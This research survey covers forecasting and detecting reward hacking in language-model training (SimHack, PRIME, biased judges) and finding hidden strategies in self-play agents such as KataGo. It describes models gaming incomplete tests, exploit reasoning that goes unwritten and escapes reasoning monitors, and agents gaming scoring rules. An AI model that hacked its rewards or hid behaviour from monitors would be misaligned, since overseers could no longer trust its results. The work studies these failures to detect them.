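SimHack then follows a recipe, meaning a choice of starting model, order of problems, learning rate and number of attempts. At each simulated step, it selects the problems that the recipe calls for and draws random outcomes from their current probabilities. If the recipe calls for 16 attempts, a draw might produce three correct programs, one hack and 12 others. These outcomes determine how the probabilities change:

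S_{t+1} ∝ α ⊙ S_t + β

Here α strengthens or weakens behaviours that the model already shows, and β adds new ones. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and ∝ means that SimHack rescales each problem's probabilities to add up to 1. In an invented example, a problem has probabilities of 0.20 for a correct attempt, 0.01 for a hack and 0.79 for anything else. If α is (1.1, 2, 1) and β is (0, 0.005, 0), the new values are 0.22, 0.025 and 0.79. Rescaling gives 0.213, 0.024 and 0.763, so the probability of a hack more than doubles in one step.

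Both α and β depend on the whole batch of outcomes, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. SimHack represents this with short lists of numbers for each problem, which describe how strongly it influences the rest and how strongly they influence it. In the replicator equation, a strategy that starts at zero stays there. In SimHack, β can introduce hacking to a problem on which the model has never hacked. (The working program applies the update to the logarithms of the odds and smooths it over several steps, but the idea is the same.)

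To find the numbers behind α and β, Deng and colleagues recorded what happened at each step of a few real training runs, which they call reference runs. They adjusted the numbers until the predicted probabilities matched the recorded behaviour as closely as possible. They then kept the numbers fixed and used SimHack to simulate recipes not used in the reference runs. The draws are random, so each simulation can reach onset at a different step. A hundred simulations give a range of likely onsets without any training on the new recipe.

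### How accurate the forecasts were

The full collection has 325 real runs across 33 recipes, with more than 19.3 million attempts. For the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They used it to forecast the results of eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model, then checked the forecasts by training that model ten times with each recipe. In this environment, the model could influence the tests that judged its code.

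On average, SimHack's median onset was 11.3 per cent away from the real one. Predicting five of each recipe's ten real runs from the other five, split at random, gave an error of 23.5 per cent. SimHack also ranked the recipes from earliest to latest onset more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation.

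A simulation can predict onset better than a few real training runs can, because onset varies widely between runs of the same recipe. The median of five real runs is therefore a rough estimate, while SimHack can simulate 100 runs with almost no compute. More real runs would probably narrow the gap.

The averages also include one recipe, with a low learning rate, on which both methods had an error of zero. This is probably because hacking never reached half of the attempts, and the researchers count the last step as the onset in such runs. Without that recipe, the average error is still clearly lower for SimHack, at 12.9 per cent, than for the real runs, at 26.9 per cent.

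The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model take. But the researchers also sampled each of 992 problems 1,024 times to estimate the starting probabilities. These roughly one million attempts are about as many as 20 ordinary runs of the larger model produce, although sampling takes less compute than training because it doesn't update the network. SimHack therefore makes most sense for a designer with many recipes to compare.

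### Changing the order of the problems

Deng and colleagues designed several new orders for the same set of problems and used SimHack to select four that should delay hacking. When they trained real models with those four, onset (the point at which half of the attempts were hacks) came 96.6 per cent later on average than with four ordinary orders. Before onset, the models also wrote correct code 4.7 per cent more often in relative terms.

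The ordinary orders were random, easiest first, most hack-prone first and least hack-prone first. Some of these led to early hacking, so the gain over a random order alone may be smaller. Hacking may also still begin in a longer run, so a delay isn't a bound.

Ordering problems from easy to hard, as designers often do, led to earlier hacking in these experiments than many other orders did. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when hacks then compete with few successful honest attempts. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits how GRPO assigns weights, since a hack gains most when the honest attempts alongside it fail. Prime Intellect's experiment with "silver" suggests that keeping problems moderately hard throughout would be safer than moving from very easy to very hard. Designers can also limit which problems enter the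 curriculum, and SimHack can rank problems by how strongly hacking on them spreads to others.

More attempts per problem also made onset earlier. A standard training step had 16 problems with 16 attempts each, or 256 attempts, while a step with 64 attempts per problem has 1,024. If every attempt has a 0.001 probability of producing a particular hack, the chance that the hack appears in a step rises from 23 to 64 per cent. Some of the earlier onset must therefore come simply from making more attempts in each step. A designer with a fixed computing budget should compare training recipes by the number of attempts before onset as well as the number of steps.

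### Warning signs inside the model

SimHack uses only the model's outward behaviour. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, asked whether a model learns something about its tests before it starts to hack them. They call this ability PRIME, from the initials of the title (it has no connection with the company Prime Intellect), and divide it into three parts:

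- Correctness self-assessment is judging whether a program really solves the problem.
- Proxy recognition is predicting whether the tests will accept the program.
- Exploit reasoning is explaining how a program could pass the tests without solving the problem.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on contest problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. They held back a complete set of tests to check which programs worked. They counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80 per cent of the incomplete tests but less than 10 per cent of the complete ones.

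The researchers measured PRIME in three ways. First, two other language models read the reasoning that the model wrote during training and scored each part of PRIME from 0 to 5. Second, the researchers showed saved versions of the model a fixed set of programs, asked directly about each one, and had the same two judges score the answers. Third, they recorded the network's internal activity just before it answered. For each part of PRIME, they subtracted the average activity for low-scoring answers from the average for high-scoring ones, then measured how far other saved versions of the model moved along the resulting direction.

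The model revealed more exploit reasoning when asked directly than it wrote while solving problems. About a third of the exploit reasoning in its answers was missing from its written reasoning. A monitor that reads only the written reasoning could therefore underestimate how much the model knows about its tests.

The three parts appeared in order. In the answers to direct questions, correctness self-assessment passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27, proxy recognition at step 47 and exploit reasoning at step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a rate of at least 25 per cent at two checks in a row, began at about step 164. In the model's internal activity, the parts appeared in the same order slightly earlier, at steps 22, 43 and 96. However, the researchers found the directions in that activity using a version of the model from step 200, after hacking had begun. The directions would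 not have been available in time to monitor a first run, so they could help only if they also worked in later runs.

To forecast hacking, the researchers combined the three parts into one score, which measured how often the model's answers for a fixed set of known hacks received at least 4 on every part. This score passed 0.35 at about step 124, roughly 40 steps before sustained hacking. They chose 0.35 to describe the results, but nearby values gave the same order of events.

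The score and the hacking rate both rise during training, so the score could seem to predict hacking only because both increase with time. To check this, Beigi and colleagues compared 200 versions of the model saved before sustained hacking began. Among versions that hacked in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, 20 more training steps brought the hacking rate to 5 per cent for those with low scores and 37 per cent for those with high scores. Versions that already hacked in 15 to 30 per cent of attempts but had low scores reached only 25 per cent, so a designer who looked only at current hacking would have worried more about the wrong models. Versions saved from the same run resemble each other, so these results amount to fewer than 200 independent tests, but the difference is large.

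A high PRIME score doesn't always lead to hacking. The researchers took the model at about step 180, when its hacking rate was 0.40, and began rewarding it based on the complete tests. The hacking rate fell to 0.06 within 20 steps and later to 0.03, while the PRIME score stayed at about 0.73. After 80 steps they brought back the incomplete tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score seems to measure an ability that the model keeps even when hacking isn't rewarded. A designer can use it to forecast hacking only if they also know that the loophole will stay open.

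Similar scores can also go with different hacking rates in different models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with a score of 0.10 and a hacking rate of 0.08, while the main model ended with a score of 0.78 and a hacking rate of 0.65. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a higher score than either, 0.82, and a hacking rate of only 0.48. A designer would therefore need to set a new alarm threshold for each kind of model.

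### Tests on other behaviours

Onset can vary just as widely when another language model judges the answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known bias, such as extra credit for certain words or for answers that praise themselves. The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. They linked these times to how often the rewarded feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. In one task, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in bad ones, and onset came at step 478. The rewarded words were slightly more common in good answers, and onset came at step 116. Learning to do the task well therefore seems to speed up some hacks and slow others.

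This pattern comes from only six runs, and the researchers identified it after the fact. For the earliest onset, a forecast based on 60 steps of data would have come only eight steps ahead. The researchers also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of hacking, but it detects onset rather than forecasting it.

EleutherAI tried to estimate how likely hacks were while they were still too rare to observe. Its team started the model's reasoning with text that leads towards a hack, counted how often a hack followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. At the first check, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low. The method missed most early hacks because they followed innocent reasoning that happened to produce a bad program. PRIME's direct questions may miss early hacks for a similar reason, since at step 40 the model that Beigi and colleagues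 trained still treated most known hacks as correct solutions.

The trend in EleutherAI's estimates was more useful than their size. It perfectly separated the cases in which a type of hack later became common from those in which it didn't. However, there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten in which the hack didn't become common came from models that had not trained on hacks. The team also trained the models to imitate examples instead of using reinforcement learning, and describes the prediction task as much easier than a real one.

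Results from one family of models may not hold for another. All of SimHack's runs used Qwen 3 models, which, according to EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, transfer hacking from one coding problem to another much less readily than GPT-OSS models do. Since α and β describe how hacking spreads between problems, SimHack would probably need new reference runs for a different family.

The strictest test of an onset forecast concerns a harmless ability. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds. Each learned to continue a repeated sequence by copying what had followed it before. Earlier research had shown that a component that looks back at the previous word forms before this ability. In Howe's models, the component appeared a median of 975 training steps before the ability, and models that formed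 it earlier almost always learned the ability earlier. Howe then fixed the forecasting rule and applied it to new models. A 300-step forecast window contained the true onset in all ten runs with one new configuration and in nine of ten with another.

Howe also tried to make the rule fail. One test used an artificial language in which the component was useful for something else, with ten runs designed to prevent the ability from developing. The component formed in all ten, so the rule gave a false alarm each time. Also requiring a sign in the model's behaviour eliminated these false alarms. In another test, halving the learning rate more than doubled the number of steps between the component forming and the ability appearing, so the fixed lead of 975 steps no longer gave the right forecast. A proportional rule, which predicts that the ability will appear at about 1.19 times the step at which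 the component forms, passed a new test on five runs.

PRIME has similar weaknesses. Its score stayed high after the switch to complete tests, so anyone using the score alone as a forecast would have had a false alarm. Its lead time of 40 steps might also change with the learning rate. PRIME could still be a useful monitor, but designers would need runs in which hacking cannot increase reward to measure its false alarm rate.

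Without a known warning sign, forecasting is harder. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave language models and statistical methods the first fifth of real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. On a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last value and 1 is perfect, the best forecaster scored 0.43 on reward curves in reinforcement learning and 0.70 on the smoother curves of ordinary language-model training. No method reliably identified in advance which runs would fail. These were training failures in general, so the result doesn't measure how well hacking can be forecast, but it gives little reason to expect hacking to be predictable from a reward curve alone.

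### From one learner to several

In both SimHack and PRIME, each model learns alone from a fixed set of problems, without the changing opponents of self-play or the new tasks of a generated curriculum. The largest model in either study is also small by current standards.

SimHack fits separate numbers for each problem, so it can rearrange a known set of problems but has no numbers for one that an environment generator has just written. Its reference runs must also come from the same environment and, like any pilot run, continue long enough for the unwanted behaviour to appear.

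An opponent can also change how much reward a strategy earns. When Beigi and colleagues changed the tests, most of the hacking disappeared within 20 steps. An opponent that learns a counter-strategy could have a similar effect, and a forecaster would have to predict when the opponent will learn it. A simulator might track the behaviour of both sides, but neither SimHack nor PRIME includes competing agents.

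Economists and computer scientists have studied one unwanted strategy among interacting learners, in which pricing programs learn to keep prices above the competitive level. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) proposes an approximate boundary for when such cooperation will take up most of the learners' time. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that programs which consistently avoid choices that have done worse than an alternative cannot sustain high prices in settings such as a market with two competing sellers. Neither result predicts the training step at which the strategy will appear. But if a designer can use domination-avoiding programs, the proof is more useful than such a prediction, because it rules out sustained high prices in the settings it covers.

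SimHack and PRIME forecast when a known behaviour will appear but can't predict what an unknown one will be. SimHack places every attempt in one of three categories. If a model found a hack that the detector didn't recognise, SimHack would count it as correct or "other" and leave it out of the forecast of hacking.

PRIME comes slightly closer to forecasting which kind of strategy will emerge. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes, the model turned to the third. Its score for explaining that loophole rose first, and 12 to 17 steps later it used the loophole more often, so the score gave some warning of which hack would come next. But the researchers had known all three loopholes from the start and had built their questions around programs that used them.

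## How are strategies found after training, and which are missed?

SimHack and PRIME both needed someone to name the unwanted strategy beforehand. Post-hoc strategy discovery looks for strategies that nobody has named yet, using recordings of trained agents, their networks, or new games against them. Some methods need only a log of where objects moved. The most demanding methods train a new opponent to find whatever the agent handles badly. In Go, such opponents found a weakness that years of self-play and public use had not revealed.

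### Counting boxes and testing skills

Baker and colleagues tracked the stages of hide-and-seek by recording how far any box or ramp moved and how many objects the agents had locked, both in the preparation phase and over the whole game. When the hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked many more boxes during preparation. When the seekers learned to use ramps, the ramps moved more once the seekers were free. When the hiders learned to defend against surfing, they locked still more boxes. They also divided this work, with teams of two and three hiders locking 25 and 36 per cent more boxes, respectively, than a lone hider.

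Box surfing, the strategy that had surprised the team, only slightly increased box movement. Someone who had the graphs but no video could easily have mistaken it for seekers pushing boxes, because the measure covers only the total distance moved, not the direction or whether anyone was standing on the box. Baker and colleagues expected good measures to become difficult and laborious to design as environments grow, and watching the games to become unmanageable. They did not trust reward either, since a team's reward can stay level whether both sides are improving or neither is.

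"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" proposed testing agents for particular skills instead. The researchers took the hide-and-seek network, replaced its final layer and trained it on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared it with a network that had no earlier training and with another, labeled "explorer" in the table, that had first been trained on a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

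| Test | Task | Result for the hide-and-seek network |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Say how many of six boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than the explorer |
| Lock and return | Lock a box, then go back to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Discover the right order for locking four boxes | Slightly better than both |
| Blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
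| Shelter | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as the untrained network, but slower to learn |

The shelter result is odd because these agents had built shelters in millions of games. A poor result on a transfer test therefore does not show that an agent lacks the strategy. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network stores its skills in a tangled form that further training cannot easily reuse. When they tested networks saved at different stages, memory improved with training, but scores on the two building tasks were unrelated to the stage the agents had reached.

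### Grouping recordings by behaviour

Researchers who count box movements have already decided that boxes matter. Clustering leaves more of that decision to an algorithm, which groups similar recordings of play. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) presents a clustering method for multiple agents. The method requires recordings of the situations the agents faced and the actions they took, but not their rewards or networks.

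A neural network compresses each recording τ into a short list of numbers z, which describes what the group did, and a further list zᵢ for each agent i. Training adjusts the network to maximise the average of:

Σ log π(aᵢ | s, zᵢ) − β [ Σ KL(q(zᵢ | τ) ‖ p(zᵢ | z)) + KL(q(z | τ) ‖ p(z)) ]

The part before β is large when an agent's own list is enough to reproduce its actions aᵢ in each situation s. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The distribution q is what the network infers from the recording, p is what it predicts without the recording, and β sets the size of the penalties. One penalty applies when an agent's list differs from what the group's list predicts, which ties individual behaviour to joint behaviour. The other keeps the group lists close to a mixture of several bell curves, so they tend to form clusters.

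In one experiment, two agents both earned reward if they stood together in region A, or if one stood in A and the other in B. They earned nothing if both stood in B or if either stayed outside the regions. Each agent had learned to go to A in some runs and B in others, so four combinations were possible. From 20,000 recordings of 50 training runs, the method found only the three joint behaviours that earned reward. In one run the pair kept switching between two of these, and the lists for each agent showed that only one agent was changing its behaviour.

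Another experiment had three agents and three hills to climb. Two training runs ended with similar total reward, but the clusters showed that only one agent behaved the same way in both. Removing the individual lists from the method raised its error in reproducing the agents' actions from 1.3 to 6.9, but hardly affected how tightly similar recordings clustered, so these lists mainly help to show which agent did what.

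Omidshafiei and colleagues also applied the method to networks that OpenAI had released from hide-and-seek. They mixed 100 recordings from each of four stages, from running and chasing to ramp defence, and removed the labels. The clusters matched OpenAI's labels well. But each label came from a single saved network, so the method may have separated the recordings partly by each network's incidental habits. The four stages also ended before box surfing, a strategy nobody expected, so the experiment did not test whether clustering can reveal such a strategy.

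A sample of recordings can miss a rare strategy, just as a few pilot runs can. Even if the sample includes some examples, there may be too few to form a cluster. Collecting more recordings throughout training takes a lot of storage, and Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest saving only those that do not fit existing clusters.

A single recording can also contain several strategies in turn. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, cut recordings of single agents into shorter pieces. Their program assigned each stretch of play a code from a fixed list of 16 or 128, linked codes by how similar they were and how often one followed another, and divided the resulting network into groups. In the submarine game Seaquest, it separated refilling with oxygen from moving down and from firing repeatedly at one spot. But three of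 the ten Seaquest groups were labelled only "exploration variety", and the researchers could not work out what one of the groups in a maze game meant.

They also adjusted the grouping until people could interpret the clusters, while acknowledging that other settings might also pick out real behaviour. This is sensible for explaining an agent to its users, but an inspector looking for unfamiliar strategies would also want to see the clusters that made no sense.

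### Looking inside a chess network

Researchers who have access to the network can look for what it has learned without waiting for it to show up in play. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* did this with probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a chess concept, such as whether a player has a passed pawn, from the network's internal activity. If h(x) is the activity in one layer for position x, the researchers fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h(x) + b is as close as possible to the true value. The true values came from formulas like those in ordinary chess programs, so the researchers could test many concepts automatically, in every layer and at many points in training.

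A probe might succeed only because the concept is easy to read off the board. To check this, the researchers also fitted probes to the network's input. Many concepts were easier to predict from the internal activity than from the input, so the network must have computed something relevant to them. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* cautions that the probes usually recovered the concepts incompletely, and that they show a correlation, not that the network uses a concept to choose its moves. A probe also can only look for a concept that somebody has already defined.

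Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) removed that last requirement in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They compared the network's activity on contrasting pairs of examples and looked for directions that separated the two, as *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* explains. Each direction is a candidate concept, and nobody has to know beforehand what it means. They kept the candidates that were both new and teachable, and turned them into chess puzzles with solutions.

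Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles of this kind before and after studying AlphaZero's solutions, and all four did better afterwards. They were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and stress its small scale, but it is good evidence that a self-play network can contain knowledge that the best human players lack and can learn.

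The AlphaZero study is much weaker evidence that such methods find everything important. Its filter discards concepts that cannot be taught from examples, though these could affect an agent's play just as much. Results from four players on a selected set of puzzles also do not show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge the method recovered.

### Searching for strategies on purpose

Researchers can search the game itself for as many different good strategies as possible, instead of studying one agent. This approach, called quality-diversity search, keeps an archive of strategies and adds a new one if it is unlike those already stored or outperforms the stored strategy most like it. The search requires a simulator to test strategies and a way to measure how different two strategies are.

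*Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025) uses a language model to write strategies as computer programs. In its pursuit game, where one car chases another, the programs ranged from simple rules to tree search and reinforcement learning. Ordinary self-play might have spent the whole run refining one of these. A person can also read the programs, which is rarely possible with a neural network. However, the archive shows which strategies the game allows, not which ones a particular trained agent has learned. It can also omit strategies that the language model would not write, and riding on a box may well be one of them.

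In the same project, attacking programs tried to extract a password from a language model, and the search then wrote defenders to stop them. Defenders also had to answer harmless questions properly, because otherwise they could have won by refusing everything. Within ten rounds, none of the attackers used in the test could get the password. *Foundation Model Self-Play* takes this as a sign that automated self-play would probably close loopholes as soon as it found them. But the result covers only attackers that already existed, and experience in Go gives good reason to doubt that such repairs will hold against new ones.

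### The circle that KataGo could not see

KataGo, a superhuman Go program, learned by self-play. To train opponents against it, Wang and colleagues used a method they call victim-play. The opponent plays a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, not KataGo's, so it learns to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When the opponent looks ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It starts with a random network and faces progressively stronger versions of KataGo.

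The researchers trained their first opponent with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and when the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games, they trained another one.

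The new opponent used about 14 per cent of KataGo's computing power and found a different flaw. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. KataGo lost the more than 97 per cent of games mentioned earlier while using 4,096 steps of search per move, already enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72 per cent of a 50-game sample. In some lost positions it failed to find the right move even with a billion steps, according to the companion website *Adversarial policies in Go*.

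Most amateurs can beat this opponent, but human experts have copied its trick. One of them, a member of the team, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90 per cent of games, and even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. The trained opponent also beat two other strong self-play programs that it had never trained against, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

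After learning about the flaw, Wang and colleagues found traces of it inside the network. They compared two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or left it open. Activity in layer 25 was similar for both, but a few parts of layer 26 responded very differently. Researchers can now examine those parts, but they needed the attack to know which two positions to compare.

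### Three attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original opponent could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used even a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and its win rate recovered to 47 per cent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and tried two of their own.

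In one, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, each time training KataGo against the latest opponent and then training the opponent to beat the new KataGo. In the other, they trained a Go program from scratch with a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this encouraged a local rule of thumb that fails on large rings. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

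| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Wins for the trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

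The rows can't be used to rank the repairs, because the researchers trained a different opponent against each one, with a different amount of computing power. The repairs made attacks harder. One new opponent, after less than 5 per cent of its training compute, beat the nine-round version in 81 per cent of games at 512 search steps but in only 4 per cent at 4,096 steps. All the opponents in the table still won by capturing rings, with variations in size and shape that a person would hardly notice.

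Another opponent beat the December 2023 version of KataGo without ring positions, winning 91 per cent of games at 512 steps. It used what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position prevents this. More search protects KataGo better against this attack than against the rings.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work, KataGo's developer gave a convincing explanation of why the repairs did not generalise. Rings can differ in size, in the space inside them and in the groups around them, which gives an enormous number of combinations. Self-play explores ordinary fights fairly well but rarely produces rings, so the network gets too few examples to learn them. A trained opponent stops exploring once it has found one or two combinations that work, so many others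 remain undiscovered. This also explains why designers can easily defend against a known attack but learn little about the next one from doing so.

According to the project's training site, KataGo has since moved its self-play to transformer networks, starting in late August 2026, which are stronger than all its earlier networks. The site lists no tests against specially trained opponents. The ratings may also be slightly inflated, according to the site, because the networks play only each other. The result for the transformer in the table is a reason not to assume that the change has removed the flaw, although that program was weaker and had no training on ring positions.

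### Would other training methods leave fewer gaps?

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because an agent that only plays opponents of its own strength and style has little reason to explore unusual positions. Results from other games are mixed. *GARIP* (2026) keeps the learner close to a running average of its own past policies. In Connect Four, a new opponent trained on a matching budget scored 0.43 against the resulting agent, and 0.44 against one trained by R-NaD, the method behind a strong program for the board game Stratego. Such opponents scored between 0.76 and 0.86 against agents from the other methods tested. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used R-NaD to train an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, and found that the agent became steadily harder to exploit as training continued.

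In the fighting game Street Fighter, by contrast, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against agents from every training method, including those that use large populations. Training with these populations still made agents more robust than training against a fixed computer player did. Such scores can reveal weaknesses but can't rule them out, because an opponent that fails to win may have had too little training or may have settled on a poor attack, as happened in several of the nine rounds with KataGo.

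### What a list of observed strategies supports

As with pilot runs, seeing a strategy is more informative than not seeing it. What designers can infer from a strategy's absence depends on how many games were played and who played them. If a strategy occurs in a share p of games, the chance of not seeing it in n independent games is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3/n. KataGo's current run has produced 106 million training games. If a position occurred in none of them, and the games were independent, a designer could be fairly confident that self-play produces it less than once in 35 million games.

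An opponent who wants that position may be able to bring it about in nearly every game. The bound of one in 35 million holds only when KataGo plays another KataGo. A better clustering method would not have helped either, because the flaw was in how KataGo would respond to a situation that hardly ever arose in its own games.

A list of strategies drawn from recordings is therefore most useful when the designer also controls who and what the agent will meet. A warehouse robot that works only with the partners and layouts in its records comes close to this. No one controls which opponents KataGo meets, because anyone can download it and train an opponent against it for as long as they like.

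## What can be learned by watching a population?

Researchers discovered KataGo's weakness by attacking the program after it was trained. Designers can instead watch agents while they learn or work together, in the hope of noticing an unwanted strategy early enough to stop it. They can track the agents' scores, the variety of strategies in the population and any behaviour that fits no known group. They can also trace how a behaviour passes from one agent to another, and read samples of what the agents do or have a model read them.

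### Scores that stand still while play improves

In self-play, reward can reveal very little about how well an agent plays. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an agent that plays a copy of itself earns zero on average, whatever its skill. Similarly, if two separate teams, such as hiders and seekers, both gain 200 Elo points, each team's expected score stays the same because the gap between them has not changed. A team's reward can even fall while it is learning something useful, as Baker and colleagues found with the defence against surfing.

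Games against saved versions give a fixed standard. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes a Go program that keeps a pool of its older networks during training and records the newest network's results in its last ten games against each of them. With only ten games between two equally strong networks, the 95 per cent margin of error on the win rate is about 31 percentage points either way. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trains agents to play simulated badminton, uses 200 rallies for each pairing, which reduces the margin to about 7 points. Even 200 rallies are barely enough to detect a lead of 50 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 57 per cent of the time.

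An average over all old opponents can hide a weakness against one of them, so *ShuttleArena* shows results in a table with a row for each version under test and a column for each opponent. A version can beat all its recent opponents and still lose to an older style, and the table shows which style. But the table covers only the opponents in the pool, so it would probably not have revealed KataGo's weakness.

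Rewards are even harder to interpret when one model sets tasks for another. If the setter's reward rises, its tasks may have improved or the solver may have got worse. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) tracked both rewards and an estimate of the tasks' learnable structure over nine rounds. It reproduced a "seesaw" seen in an earlier system, with reward shifting back and forth between the two roles. It also found that reward can rise steadily while the tasks become unstable or degenerate.

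### Variety and newcomers

Self-play favours strategies that are hard to beat and does not look for every way of beating an opponent, as *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) points out. A population can therefore grow stronger while its members become more alike, so designers need to measure diversity separately. One measure, borrowed from ecology, is Simpson's index. If pᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, the index is:

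D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

The diversity index D is the chance that two random draws from the population give different strategies. With three equally common strategies, D is 0.67. If one of them grows to 90 per cent and the other two shrink to 5 per cent each, D falls to 0.19. A sharp fall is therefore a sign that one strategy is taking over. D barely changes when a new strategy first appears, though. If a fourth strategy takes 1 per cent of the population, D only rises from 0.667 to 0.673.

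High diversity is not necessarily a good sign. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put groups of ten language-model agents in simulated towns for 15 days and used Simpson's index to measure the diversity of the relationships they declared, such as "rival" or "best friend". The town with the highest score, 0.81, ended with three of its ten agents alive.

Designers can look for new strategies directly by running the clustering methods described earlier at intervals during training and counting the recordings that fit no existing cluster.

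### What 10,000 clean games rule out

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen games and find no instance of an unwanted strategy. As with KataGo's training games, the upper limit on the strategy's frequency at 95 per cent confidence is about 3/n, where n is the number of games read, so it could still occur in up to 0.03 per cent of games. Hide-and-seek took 380 million games to reach box surfing, and 0.03 per cent of those is about 114,000. To lower the limit to 100 games in 380 million, reviewers would have to read more than 11 million.

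This calculation holds only if reviewers recognise the strategy every time they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, the limit doubles to about 228,000 games. Reviewers can also miss a strategy that is used only briefly. A sample of 10,000 games spread evenly over the run includes one game in 38,000. The hiders learned ramp defence within about 10 million games, and the sample would contain only 263 games from a period of that length. If a strategy appeared in 1 per cent of the games in that period, reviewers would have a 7 per cent chance of never seeing it. They could improve their chances of finding it by reading more of the latest games, or more of those with unusually high reward, but the limit of 0.03 per cent would then no longer apply to the whole run.

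A strategy this rare can still become common, because reinforcement multiplies whatever earns more reward than the alternatives. Suppose that each update raises the odds of a strategy (its probability divided by the probability of everything else) by 10 per cent. A strategy that starts at 1 per cent then needs 48 updates to reach half of all games. One that starts at 0.03 per cent, about 33 times rarer, needs 85, which is less than twice as many. Training may not need many examples, either. In the puzzle experiments described earlier, a language model had an even chance of learning a rare action after about 35 groups with a success. The 380 million games contained 114,000 examples, far more than 35, though examples scattered so thinly might have less effect.

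Reading agents' own notes can reveal exploits sooner than studying their scores. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI research system whose agents gamed their scoring rules on four occasions. In two of them, the agents' reports described the exploit before the operator found it in the scores. One set of agents had listed the loophole under "review risk" in their final message. Designers can't count on such openness. Citing earlier research, Vaid (2026) notes in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide the behaviour rather than stop.

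### Dating the start of reward hacking

Reviewers need to know whether a behaviour occurred and when it began. In the biased-judge experiments described earlier, Wang and colleagues designed their training runs so they could date the start of hacking. They trained a small language model to follow instructions or to answer health questions. One judge scored the quality of each answer, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a certain feature. The researchers tried four features on each task: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a set format.

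They defined onset using two signals. One was the average gap between the score with the bonus and the score without it. The other was the share of high-scoring answers that had the rewarded feature. Onset was the first step at which both signals, after smoothing, passed their thresholds. Since any choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and took the most common result as the onset. For the six runs that led to hacking, they then tested whether their detection agent could find the same step without seeing the quality score or knowing about the bonus:

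| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Best agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Phrases of blessing | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
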